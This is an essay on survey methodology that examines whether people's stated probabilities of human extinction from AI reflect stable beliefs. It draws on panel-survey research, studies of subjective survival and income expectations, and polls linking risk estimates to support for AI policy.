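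Some of these people welcome the end of the world, which offers a way to test whether high estimates come from fear or expectation. If they come from fear, people who welcome the end should give lower estimates than people who are equally sure it is coming but are afraid of it. If they come from expectation, the two groups should give similar estimates.

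## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Martin could give a set of numbers that all obey the rules of probability on Monday, and a different, equally coherent set a month later. If nothing had happened in between to change his mind, it would be hard to say which set he believed. For about 75 years, political scientists have run surveys that interview the same people more than once, mostly about policies and candidates. They have found that people often change their answers, and they still disagree about why.

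### Fixed opinions and coin-flips

Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960 on subjects such as foreign aid, school desegregation and housing. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse guessed from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

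The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If the answers differed because people had changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have predicted less well, since opinions have more time to drift in four years than in two.

Converse concluded that on each issue the public consisted mainly of people with fixed opinions and people who answered as if by tossing a coin. Neither group's answers grow less alike as the years pass, so the correlation between earlier and later answers doesn't fall. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse had chosen this question for the test because it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened to change anyone's mind about it. He put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with fixed opinions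 on it. The model fitted the other questions somewhat less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

The nonattitude reading takes its name from Converse's work, but his results also suggest that we shouldn't assume a stable answer is a belief. The most stable answers in his data were about which party people identified with, and he classed these as pure feeling towards a group. Similarly, Ruth could say 20% in three interviews in a row because she distrusts AI companies just as much each time.

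### Were the questions to blame?

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) applies a different model to Converse's study and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Achen assumed that people hold stable positions but that vague questions and answer categories make their answers vary. Someone who is mildly in favour of foreign aid may choose "agree" one year and "not sure" two years later because neither quite fits. Once he allowed for this measurement error, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also pointed out that Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simplistic wording made them hard to answer.

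Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who brought up an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. He reasoned that bad questions should have made everyone's answers unstable. Achen found only slight differences between kinds of people in how much their answers varied. But *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites later studies in which people who knew more about politics gave answers with less random variation. Those studies support Converse on this point, although well-informed people may also be better at working out what a vague question means.

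Two interviews can't settle the matter. Suppose 1,000 people say whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more likely than a coin landing heads ten times in a row. Here are three ways they might behave:

- **Fixed or random:** 360 people always say yes, and 640 answer at random.
- **Steady leaning with error:** 800 people lean towards yes and 200 towards no, and everyone gives the answer they lean towards four times out of five.
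- **Real change:** everyone has a real opinion, but between one interview and the next 160 of the 680 who said yes change to no, and 160 of the 320 who said no change to yes.

The table shows what we would expect on average.

| | Fixed or random | Steady leaning with error | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in interviews 1 and 2 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| Correlation between interviews 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
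| Correlation between interviews 1 and 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| "Yes" in interview 3 among the 320 who had switched | 160 | 218 | 202 |

After two interviews, all three publics look the same. The third interview can reveal real change, because the correlation between answers falls as the gap between interviews gets longer only if people's views really change. It also helps separate Converse's explanation from Achen's. If people either hold fixed views or answer at random, everyone who switched was answering at random, so half of them say yes the third time. If everyone has a steady leaning, most of those who switched lean towards yes and happened to say no once, so about two thirds say yes the third time.

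This works in the example only because opinion is lopsided. If equal numbers leaned each way, half of the switchers would say yes under either explanation, and researchers would need a fourth interview. According to Zaller and Feldman, panels with three and five interviews strongly suggest that almost all the switching on actual policy questions is random. Such panels are better at ruling out real change than at showing where the randomness comes from.

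### Many thoughts, one answer

Zaller and Feldman's theory is that people have a mixture of conflicting reasons and answer from whichever ones come to mind. They therefore think both sides were wrong to assume that a person has either one opinion or none. One of their respondents, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

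They tested the theory in 1987 by interviewing people twice, a month apart, about three issues. Before answering, some respondents had to say what came to mind when they thought about each side of the question. About three quarters of these people showed some sign of conflict on each issue. On whether government should guarantee jobs and living standards, 88% of those whose remarks all favored the same side in both interviews gave the same answer twice. The figure was 63% for those whose remarks were evenly balanced, but there were only 16 of them.

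What people said in one interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. The teacher sounded certain both times. So a pollster can't identify unstable answers just by noticing who hesitates.

The theory fits Ruth well. In one interview she might remember that some people who build AI are frightened, and say 25%. In the next she might think of past scares that came to nothing, and say 10%. She wouldn't be making up either answer, and if she answered often enough, her average would settle in the range that sounds reasonable to her.

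If Ruth's answers averaged 18% over many interviews and Martin's averaged 4%, the survey would have found a real difference between them, however much each wavered. If everyone's answers averaged about the same, the differences in any one survey would be noise.

### Opinions about an imaginary law

In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion, the share fell to roughly a tenth or less.

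So people can give opinions about things that don't exist, but most won't if they have an easy way to decline to answer. In the experiments on partisan bias, many people also chose "don't know" over a factual answer when it earned them a little money. Surveys that ask for a percentage chance of extinction often don't offer a way to decline.

Still, an opinion about an imaginary law isn't necessarily random. Someone who distrusts the government might assume that a law with such a vague name had a bad purpose, and say it should be repealed. She would be expressing a real attitude, and would probably give the same answer next year.

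A "don't know" option doesn't neatly separate people who have opinions from those who don't. Zaller and Feldman reproduce results from a 1980 panel that asked about relations with Russia and about government services, and let people say they hadn't thought about the issue. On both questions, only about half gave the same answer in January and June, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance. Fewer than half of the people who were unsure about Russia in January were still unsure in June, and only about a third of those unsure about government services were.

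Offering "don't know" could also remove people who have vague beliefs. Ruth might well choose it because she has no exact figure in mind, even though she would reject both 0% and 90%. It would be better to let people say they don't know and then ask for their best guess. If their guesses changed much more between interviews than other people's numbers did, the people who chose "don't know" would have something close to nonattitudes. If the guesses were about as stable, most of those people would just be modest.

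### Minutes apart

People may learn something new between interviews held months apart, or remember their earlier answers if the interviews are close together. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tried to avoid both problems by repeating a question within the same survey, after a few similar questions. Most of their questions asked people to choose between two imaginary candidates with different characteristics, and such questions are easy to confuse. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

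Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone answered at random. This could mean that 46% of people answered at random and the rest always gave the same answer, or that everyone had a preference and chose it about 87% of the time. In the second case, the chance of switching is 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%.

Jenke and King argue that neither missing opinions nor bad questions explain most of this. They compared four questions from a major election survey with improved versions and found no significant difference in how often people switched. They also put the same preliminary question before both versions of the main one, so that the same thoughts would be fresh in people's minds. This hardly reduced switching either, which counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation, at least over a few minutes. The thoughts that come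 to mind probably vary more over a month.

Their own explanation is that people choose partly at random even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote for four offices. Someone who wanted the best chance of being right each time would have picked A all four times, but 45% didn't. Splitting your votes can be a deliberate way to hedge, though, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The 23% is more useful as a benchmark. If people switched about that often on a yes-or-no question about extinction, their answers would be about as stable as their choices between candidates.

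### Certainty and accuracy over time

People who say they are certain of an answer may be less certain when asked again, especially if the answer is wrong. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) found that people who were completely certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 95% in a later survey, while those who were completely certain of a wrong answer gave it only about 75%. Graham thinks most confident errors are guesses based on mistaken reasoning, and that answers given with middling or low certainty are close to blind guesses.

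Ruth's 20% could still be a settled view rather than a blind guess. To compare her with Graham's respondents, a pollster would have to ask how sure she is of the 20% itself. Even if she said she was very sure, it would be worth asking for her probability again later to see whether it had changed.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, suggests that the format of a forecast affects how consistent people seem. The study followed 1,147 people through seven surveys, five of which included forecasting tasks. One question was about the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a future date. In the probability format, people divided 100% among ranges of possible values. In the quantile format, they named the values they thought the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

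Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, but with the formats swapped. The correlation between people's accuracy in the two surveys was 0.26 for probabilities and 0.58 for quantiles. Because of the swap, these correlations measure whether people who were accurate in the first survey tended to be accurate in the fifth, not how often they repeated an answer.

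The scoring may explain part of the difference. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, probability scores bunched together when events turned out as expected, which makes good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. Still, an ordinary probability question may make people look less consistent than they are. The quantile format doesn't directly fit a yes-or-no event like extinction, but researchers could use it to ask how many deaths AI will cause by 2100. They couldn't score the answers without knowing the outcome, but they could ask the same people twice and check whether their answers were similar.

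### News or noise

Suppose a pollster asks the same people for their probability of human extinction before and after a frightening story about AI. Some answers will rise and others will fall, but many would have changed without the story, so the direction of a person's change isn't enough to show whether the story alarmed them.

Extreme answers are especially misleading because of what statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose the average answer is 26% in both interviews, the answers are equally spread out each time, and the correlation between the two interviews is 0.5. People who averaged 60% the first time were 34 points above the mean, so we should expect them to average about 17 points above it the second time, or 43%. They will seem to have become much less worried, and the people with the lowest answers will seem to have become more worried, even if nobody has changed their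 mind.

With three interviews, researchers can estimate how much of the movement is real. In a method that the sociologist David Heise proposed in 1969, each correlation between interviews depends on two things: how reliable the answers are, and how far people's underlying views have stayed in the same order. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, then

reliability = (*r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃) / *r*₁₃

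Suppose the first two interviews take place in a quiet period and the story breaks before the third. The correlations are 0.54 between the first and second, 0.42 between the second and third, and 0.38 between the first and third. The reliability is then 0.54 × 0.42 / 0.38, or about 0.6. The stability of people's underlying views is 0.38 / 0.42, or 0.9, in the quiet period and 0.38 / 0.54, or 0.7, in the period when the story breaks. So people's answers are noisy throughout, but their views change more when there is news.

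The method assumes that the answers are equally reliable each time and that the errors are unrelated. If people remember their earlier number and repeat it, their answers will look more reliable than they are. If the story raised everyone's estimate by ten points, the correlations wouldn't change, so researchers also have to check whether the average changed.

When people's estimates of extinction risk rise after a news story about AI, researchers can learn more by checking whose estimates changed and on which questions. If the story gave people evidence about AI, estimates should change more among those who heard about it than among those who didn't, and estimates for asteroids should stay about the same. If estimates for asteroids rise too, the story has probably just put people in a gloomy mood. A rise that disappears within a few weeks also points to mood, though people may simply have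 decided that the story was less serious than it first seemed.

Polls that question a new sample each time reveal little about whether individuals give consistent answers, because they show only how the totals change. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey answered the extinction questions twice, but on different scales, so a change in someone's answer could reflect instability, the new format, or both.

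A proper retest would put exactly the same extinction questions to the same people at least three times. The first two interviews should be a few weeks apart, in a period without much AI news, to show how much people's answers normally vary. The third could follow a major AI story, and a fourth some months later would show whether any change had lasted. Each interview should also include:

- the chance of extinction from nuclear war and from an asteroid
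- the chance of something unlikely but familiar, such as a severe flood in the respondent's town
- how worried the respondent is about AI, and how far he or she trusts the companies
- which recent stories about AI the respondent has heard of

A number like 20% is much easier to remember than a choice between two imaginary candidates, so the last interview should end by asking people to recall their earlier answers. Researchers should also compare the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who dropped out, because those who stayed may be more interested in AI than the public as a whole, and therefore give more stable answers.

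If estimates for AI were much less reliable than estimates for floods, that would support the nonattitude reading. If they were about as reliable, the worry and trust questions would become more important. On the attitude reading, Ruth's number should fall when she comes to trust the companies more, even if she has learned nothing new about the danger of AI. On the belief reading, it should change when she learns something about the danger, even if her trust in the companies stays the same. Much real news would change both her trust and what she knows about the danger, so the most informative stories would be those that affect only one, such as a scandal over an AI company's taxes.

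## How good are ordinary people's probabilities when they can be checked?

Ruth could say 20% every month for a year, and we still couldn't check whether she was right. But people also give percentage chances for events in their own lives, such as being arrested next year or living to 75, and researchers can later find out what happened. The predictive validity of these answers (how well they predict what later happens to people or what they do) is a fair standard for numbers about extinction, and we shouldn't expect more of Ruth's estimate for AI than of her estimate of her own lifespan.

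### From plans to percentages

Surveys of American households used to ask people whether they intended to buy things such as cars. The economist Juster (1966), in *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, objected that many respondents take such questions to be about purchases they have already considered in detail. For example, a couple whose old car may not last the winter answer no because they have no plan to replace it, even though they may well end up buying another.

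Juster compared a survey of buying intentions with one that asked for the probability of buying. The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did. Most of the improvement came from people who had no intention of buying or said they didn't know, because their probabilities divided them into groups that bought cars at different rates. So people who say "don't know" to one question can still have a predictive expectation that a different question can reveal.

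Most economists nevertheless went on inferring people's expectations from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that this doesn't work well, because the same choice can fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. A man who saves nothing for retirement may expect to die at 60, or he may expect to live to 90 and prefer to spend the money now. We can't tell which from his savings, so Manski recommended asking people for probabilities, as economists have increasingly done since the early 1990s.

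*Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations* (Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2017) recalls that when Manski was designing questions for a national survey of teenagers in 1995, its directors insisted on phrases such as "very likely" because they thought young people couldn't handle probabilities. Manski argued for percentages, objecting that the phrases were ambiguous. A "likely" snowfall in December, for example, may mean a higher probability than a "likely" snowfall in October. Phrases sometimes predict people's behaviour as well as numbers do, but researchers can't compare "very likely" with an actual rate to tell whether people were too optimistic.

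### Will you live to 75?

The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, interviews people in late middle age every two years. In 1992 interviewers asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, "the chances you will live to be 75 or more", and then asked the same about 85. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival* (Hurd and McGarry, 2002) treated these ratings as probabilities, so an answer of 6 meant 60%.

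People born between 1931 and 1941 gave themselves an average 65% chance of living to 75, close to the 68% in life tables, which show death rates by age. But people with little idea of the answer might also average somewhere near the middle of the scale, so the close match may not show much knowledge. People did less well on the harder test of estimating their chance of living to 85, averaging 43% against 35% in the life tables. The men's answers implied that a man who reached 75 would have a 62% chance of reaching 85, compared with 41% in the life tables. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) also reports that many people fail to allow for how death rates rise with age.

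The individual answers are more informative than the averages. By the second interview, about two years later, 183 of the 11,090 people in Hurd and McGarry's sample had died. In 1992, those who died had given themselves an average chance of 45% of living to 75, compared with 65% among those who survived. Some of this difference reflects illnesses that an interviewer could have asked about. But when Hurd and McGarry compared people of the same age, sex, income, smoking habits and medical history, those who answered 0 were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to die within two years than those who answered 10, a difference about as large as the average risk of dying. Allowing for how healthy people said they were reduced the difference to 0.9 points.

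About a fifth of respondents said 5 out of 10. Their death rate was similar to that of people who answered between 3 and 7, so they seem to have belonged in the middle of the scale, even though some may have chosen 5 to avoid the question. Answers of 0 were harder to interpret. Some of the people who gave them were in real danger, while others probably misunderstood the question or gave a convenient answer.

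Hurd and McGarry also looked at what made people change their answers between the two interviews. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that are unlikely to be due to chance. The rows about parents show the effects on daughters.

| What happened between interviews | Chance of living to 75 | Chance of living to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of cancer | −11* | −10* |
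| Mother died before 75 | −12* | −20* |
| Mother died between 75 and 84 | −1 | −8* |
| Father died before 75 | −13* | −9 |
| Husband or wife died | −9* | −2 |
| Brother or sister died | −1 | 0 |

When a mother died at 80, her daughter typically lowered her estimate of her own chance of living to 85 but barely changed her estimate for 75. If she had simply been expressing grief, both estimates should have fallen. She seems to have used her mother's age at death as evidence of how long she herself would live. Parents' deaths also had no clear effect on how people rated their current health, so the survival answers reflected what people expected as well as how they felt.

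Some results don't fit this pattern. Sons hardly changed their estimated chance of reaching 85 when their mothers died between 75 and 84. Few parents died before 75 (roughly 40 mothers and under 25 fathers), so the estimated effects of those deaths are imprecise. People also lowered their estimated chance of reaching 75 when they lost a husband or wife, but not when they lost a brother or sister, even though only the sibling is a close genetic relative. That looks more like the effect of feeling, although bereavement may itself shorten people's lives.

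The case for reading survey probabilities as beliefs is probably strongest for the survival questions. Even so, age, smoking, cancer and the other factors together explained only about 2.5% of the variation in who died, and adding people's own probabilities increased that figure by about a fifteenth. Nobody can tell which apparently healthy 55-year-old will die within two years, so a probability can be reasonable without being much use for predicting which individuals will die.

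### Earnings and prices

Americans' probabilities about their future income are also informative. Hurd and McGarry describe a 1998 study in which the economist Jeffrey Dominitz used people's stated probabilities to estimate how much they expected to earn and how uncertain they were. These estimates predicted their later earnings. Changes in people's expectations over time also tended to go with changes in what they actually earned.

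Inflation is a better comparison with extinction in one respect, because it affects the whole country and people can't learn about it just by thinking about themselves. According to Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, Americans' average forecasts of the rise in "prices in general" had tracked official inflation, but many individuals' forecasts seemed far too high.

Interviews showed that some of these people were thinking about petrol or food, whose prices had risen quickly. In a later experiment, the researchers asked a random group about "inflation" instead, and that group's answers were closer to the official figures and to each other. So a number can look absurd because someone gave a sensible answer to a slightly different question. A respondent who hears "human extinction" and thinks of the collapse of civilisation would likewise overestimate the probability of extinction, without any anger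 at AI companies.

### Teenagers and death

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth eventually asked for percentages, as Manski had wanted. He helped Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and their colleagues write the questions, and they tested the wording by having teenagers think aloud as they answered. The survey asked roughly 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16 for the chances of 18 events in their lives, then followed these respondents for years.

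For most events the answers were useful. On average, teenagers were about right on their chances of being arrested in the next year and of finishing high school by 20, though they were too optimistic about having a job. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report correlations (gamma) of 0.27 to 0.64 between the answers and what happened. Gamma is based on pairs of teenagers who gave different probabilities and only one of whom experienced the event. A pair is in the right order if that teenager gave the higher probability, and gamma is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A gamma of 0.27 means that about 64% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means that 82% were.

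Persoskie (2013), in *How well can adolescents really judge risk?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a less favourable conclusion. A few simple facts about teenagers usually predicted what would happen to them better than their own estimates did. For arrests, teenagers' estimates had a gamma of 0.42, while whether they had been arrested before had a gamma of 0.71. Adding their estimates to the other facts hardly improved the predictions. Of the girls who became pregnant, 53% had put their chance of pregnancy at zero a year earlier, as had 30% of the teenagers who were arrested for their chance of arrest.

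But the teenagers' answers about death were far less accurate. On average they gave themselves an 18% chance of dying in the next year. The true chance was about 0.08%, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Adolescent Risk and Vulnerability* (2001). Among 3,436 teenagers, an 18% chance would mean more than 600 deaths in a year, rather than the expected three or so.

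They also hardly distinguished between one year and several. Their average estimate of the chance of dying before age 20, about four years away, was only 20%. Someone who faced an 18% risk every year would have a 55% chance of dying within four years. Of the teenagers who gave different answers to the two questions, a third gave the lower number for the longer period, which breaks the rules of probability.

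### Why were they so wrong?

Part of the explanation is that people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know. Teenagers thinking aloud sometimes said it when they had no idea. One, asked about the chance of getting HIV from sex, reasoned that it could happen or not, so it was "up in the air". In a later Dutch survey, people who answered 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had meant "don't know".

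Suppose a fifth of teenagers say 50% because they have no idea, and the rest give an average of 10%. The overall average will be 18%. These numbers are invented, but they fit the actual answers fairly well, since those had a large cluster at 50% and a median of about 10%. Answers of 50% from teenagers who had no idea could therefore explain much of the gap between the average and the median, but not why the median was still more than a hundred times too high.

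In *Adolescents' Perceived Risk of Dying*, Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2009) used the national survey and a smaller one of 256 younger pupils to examine whether teenagers' numbers reflected the danger in their lives. In both surveys, teenagers who reported direct threats, such as an unsafe neighbourhood, gave higher chances of dying. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude that teenagers were sensitive to how their risk compared with other people's, but not to how big it was. For example, a boy in a dangerous part of town is right to give a higher number than a boy in a safe part, even if he says 25% when he should say 0.2%.

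Other surveys support this. *Health Status and Behavioral Outcomes for Youth who Anticipate a High Likelihood* reports that 14.7% of 20,594 young Americans saw at least a 50% chance that they wouldn't live to 35. Drug use, suicide attempts, arrests and injuries from fights all predicted that expectation in later interviews. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many youth expect to die early, new APPC study finds* reports that about one in 15 people aged 14 to 22 expected to die before 30, and links this expectation to dropping out of school and planning suicide.

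These findings support the belief reading less than they seem to. Teenagers who have lost hope may say 50% because that is how life feels, and their answers will still correlate with what they later do. Predictive validity rules out numbers that people pick at random, but not numbers that express a feeling. The daughters who distinguished 75 from 85 are stronger evidence of belief, because hopelessness wouldn't lead anyone to do that.

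Another, less emotional explanation is that errors tend to push estimates of very rare events upwards. Hakes and Viscusi (2003) note in *Dead Reckoning* that early research found people overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones. The adults whose estimates of their chances of living to 85 were too close to their estimates for 75 may have been making a milder version of the same mistake.

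Adults have this problem too. In a survey of 3,000 adults in Malawi, answers about HIV mostly obeyed the rules of probability and matched what people said about their own behaviour. But they put their own chances of dying much higher than the actual death rate among people like them.

Critics of percentage questions pointed to the teenagers' answers about death, and the survey's managers dropped all the expectation questions from the next few rounds. The managers later brought the questions back because they had proved useful, but left out the ones about dying. I think that was reasonable for a survey of young people's prospects, but unfortunately the questions about dying are the ones most like a question about extinction.

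### Why expectations move choices so little

People who believe what they tell pollsters should also act on it, at least where acting is worthwhile, and to some extent they do. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff cite research showing that Americans who gave themselves lower chances of survival were more likely to retire and claim their state pensions early, and that Dutch people who expected the stock market to rise were more likely to own shares.

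But the links are often weak. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, surveyed wealthy clients of the investment company Vanguard and matched their answers with records of what they owned and when they traded. Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the average difference was small. Changes in an investor's expectations didn't predict when she would trade, but if she did trade, they helped predict whether she would buy or sell, and how much.

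A weak link can come from errors in the answers. Suppose investors put an extra two percentage points of their savings into shares for every extra point of return they really expect. If only 60% of the variation in their survey answers reflects real differences in expectation, and the rest is random error, then

measured effect = true effect × reliability = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

Statisticians call this attenuation. The link weakens further when some investors don't act on their expectations. If only half ever adjust their savings, the measured effect falls to 0.6, less than a third of the effect among those who do.

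Giglio and colleagues found evidence consistent with both explanations. The link was stronger among investors who were more confident in their answers, which probably contained less error. It was also stronger among those who paid more attention to their investments and traded more often. People seem to have some idea of how precise their own expectations are. In the inflation research, those who said they were more uncertain also changed their forecasts more from one survey to the next.

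The link is clearer when people have to choose on the spot. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff describe an experiment in which people chose between a fixed payment and an investment that rose with inflation, knowing that two of them would receive what they had chosen. People who expected more inflation wanted a larger fixed payment to give up the investment.

Even wealthy investors, who have money at stake and can act in a few minutes, often do little about what they expect. So if people who give high probabilities of extinction live much like everyone else, that is only weak evidence that they don't believe their answers.

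### Nobody has inside information about extinction

People can predict their own lives partly because they know things about themselves that researchers don't. *Subjective Probabilities in Household Surveys* (Hurd, 2009) concludes that stated probabilities predict outcomes well where people have a lot of this private information, as they do about survival and retirement. Ruth knows how her mother died and whether she gets out of breath on the stairs, but she has no such knowledge about human extinction.

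Extinction would also happen to everyone at once. If Ruth says 20% and Martin says 15%, it can't be because she is in more danger, since they are estimating the same event. So even the teenagers' limited success, with those in more danger giving higher numbers, has no equivalent here.

People may do better at comparing one danger with another. In the 1970s, psychologists told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People usually knew which causes were the most and least common, though they made serious mistakes about many of them. That gives some reason to trust the public's ranking of extinction risks more than its percentages. But people may be worse at ranking extinction risks than causes of death, because they often hear about deaths from cancer and car crashes and have no past human extinction to learn from.

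The size of the numbers is the least trustworthy part of people's answers. The median teenager answered about 10% for a risk of less than one in a thousand, so people might give a median answer of 5% or 15% for extinction whether the true risk were tiny or really that high. We can't correct the figure by dividing it by a hundred or so, because the error depends on the size of the true risk. Adults' answers about living to 75, for example, needed almost no correction.

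Experience with a risk can correct people's estimates of it, but nobody gets that experience with extinction. One study that followed teenagers found that after they started doing things like drinking and driving, they lowered their high estimates of the risks.

Pollsters could still find out how each respondent uses the percentage scale for rare and deadly events. They could ask people for the chance that they themselves will die within a year, check the answers against life tables for their age and sex, and then ask about extinction. If people who gave realistic answers about their own deaths still put extinction from AI at 15%, it would be harder to attribute that number to the scale. If the high numbers came mostly from people who also gave themselves a one in five chance of dying within the year, the scale would be the more likely explanation.

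## Do people's estimates predict which AI policies they support?

Ruth's estimate of 20% may be far too high, but if she believes it, it should affect what she wants governments to do. Telling a pollster that she supports a law requires no sacrifice, so her excuses for keeping her pension don't apply.

In the June 2023 survey behind the 15% median, Rethink Priorities also asked people whether they agreed with the public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. But Rethink Priorities didn't publish how people's agreement was related to their estimates, and we can't work it out from the totals. About half of adults gave an estimate of 15% or less. The 59% who agreed could be everyone in the upper half plus 18% of the lower half, or the reverse.

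In the April 2023 survey, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and 66% thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely". Those shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of adults, or a third of the pause's supporters, gave both answers. They may have been thinking of later decades, or of something other than extinction.

Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies, and that others may support such policies without thinking AI is as serious as a pandemic.

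### An audience at Harvard

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the same people for a probability and a priority twice in one evening. The March 2026 event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

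Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody did much to impede the companies. They also rated their confidence in their answer and said whether they agreed with the global-priority statement.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median range | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
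| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agreed with the statement | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The people in this audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they are not typical. In a July 2023 poll, only 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement. There was also no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the talk.

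All three measures rose, but Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people who raised their probability were the ones who came to agree more strongly that AI should be a global priority. Because 93% already agreed at the start, any relationship would have been hard to detect. At that point, 43% of the audience gave a probability below 40%, so at least 36% of the audience must have given a probability in that range and still agreed.

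People who changed their probability also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. I don't find this very convincing, because a good speaker can also make people surer of a feeling. The differences between newcomers and experts are better evidence. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their probability and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their probability, and two lowered it. We'd expect this if people were responding to arguments, since the experts had presumably heard most of them before.

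### Surveys of voters and adults

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023. Each person used a slider from 0 to 100% to say how likely AI was to cause each of 18 harms, including human extinction, in the next decade or two. They then chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely.

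Voters thought the harms were likelier than the researchers did, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. That doesn't mean the voters with the highest estimates were the ones who wanted to slow it down, because the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, the researchers make their living from AI, and 99 of the 118 were men.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues have made their anonymised data public, so anyone could check whether voters' extinction estimates predict the pace of AI development they prefer. Ideally, the analysis would also control for their estimates of the other 17 harms, such as job losses and the erosion of privacy. If the extinction estimate still predicted support for a pause, a general habit of giving high numbers couldn't explain the relationship. No one appears to have published this analysis. It could detect only a fairly strong relationship, because weighting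 reduces the effective sample size from 396 voters to about 140.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published association. (This is Justin Bullock, not the Bullock who paid partisans for correct answers.) The study used a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023 and measured perceived risk by averaging their agreement with four statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. One was "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The other three were that AI may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations.

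They then compared people with the same demographics, political orientation, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. Among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation (1.6 points) higher, support for slowing AI down was 0.49 standard deviations higher (about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale), and support for banning some advanced AI was 0.59 standard deviations higher (about 1.0 point). Demographics and trust together explained 28% of the variation in support for a slowdown and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

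These relationships are strong, but they involve agreement with four statements about risk rather than anyone's probability of extinction. Three of the statements concern harm in general, and people agreed with all three more than with the one about extinction. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statements a survey gives them, which would make perceived risk and support for bans rise together. The slowdown measure included a statement opposing regulation, which partly cancels out this tendency, but the measure of bans had no such statement. That may be one reason the association with bans is larger. The data are public, so researchers could repeat the analysis with the extinction statement alone.

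Other recent surveys measure something even further from a probability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to place AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and asks whether AI requires regulation. An illustrator who has lost work to AI could choose "always a risk" without thinking about extinction. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) asked separately about the likelihood and the risk of 71 possible developments in AI. Experts thought the developments more likely than the public did, but less risky. So we can't treat a rating of "risk" as a rough probability.

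### Why a correlation is not enough

If the voters who gave extinction the highest probabilities also supported a pause most strongly, worry or distrust might explain both answers.

Trust in AI companies illustrates the problem. Bullock and colleagues found that one standard deviation more trust in the companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for a slowdown. Controlling for perceived risk reduced that figure to 0.14 and eliminated the relationship between trust and support for bans. People who distrust the companies may conclude that AI is dangerous and therefore want to restrict it, or they may agree with any statement that makes AI look bad, whether it is about risk or policy. Bullock and colleagues say they couldn't test what causes what.

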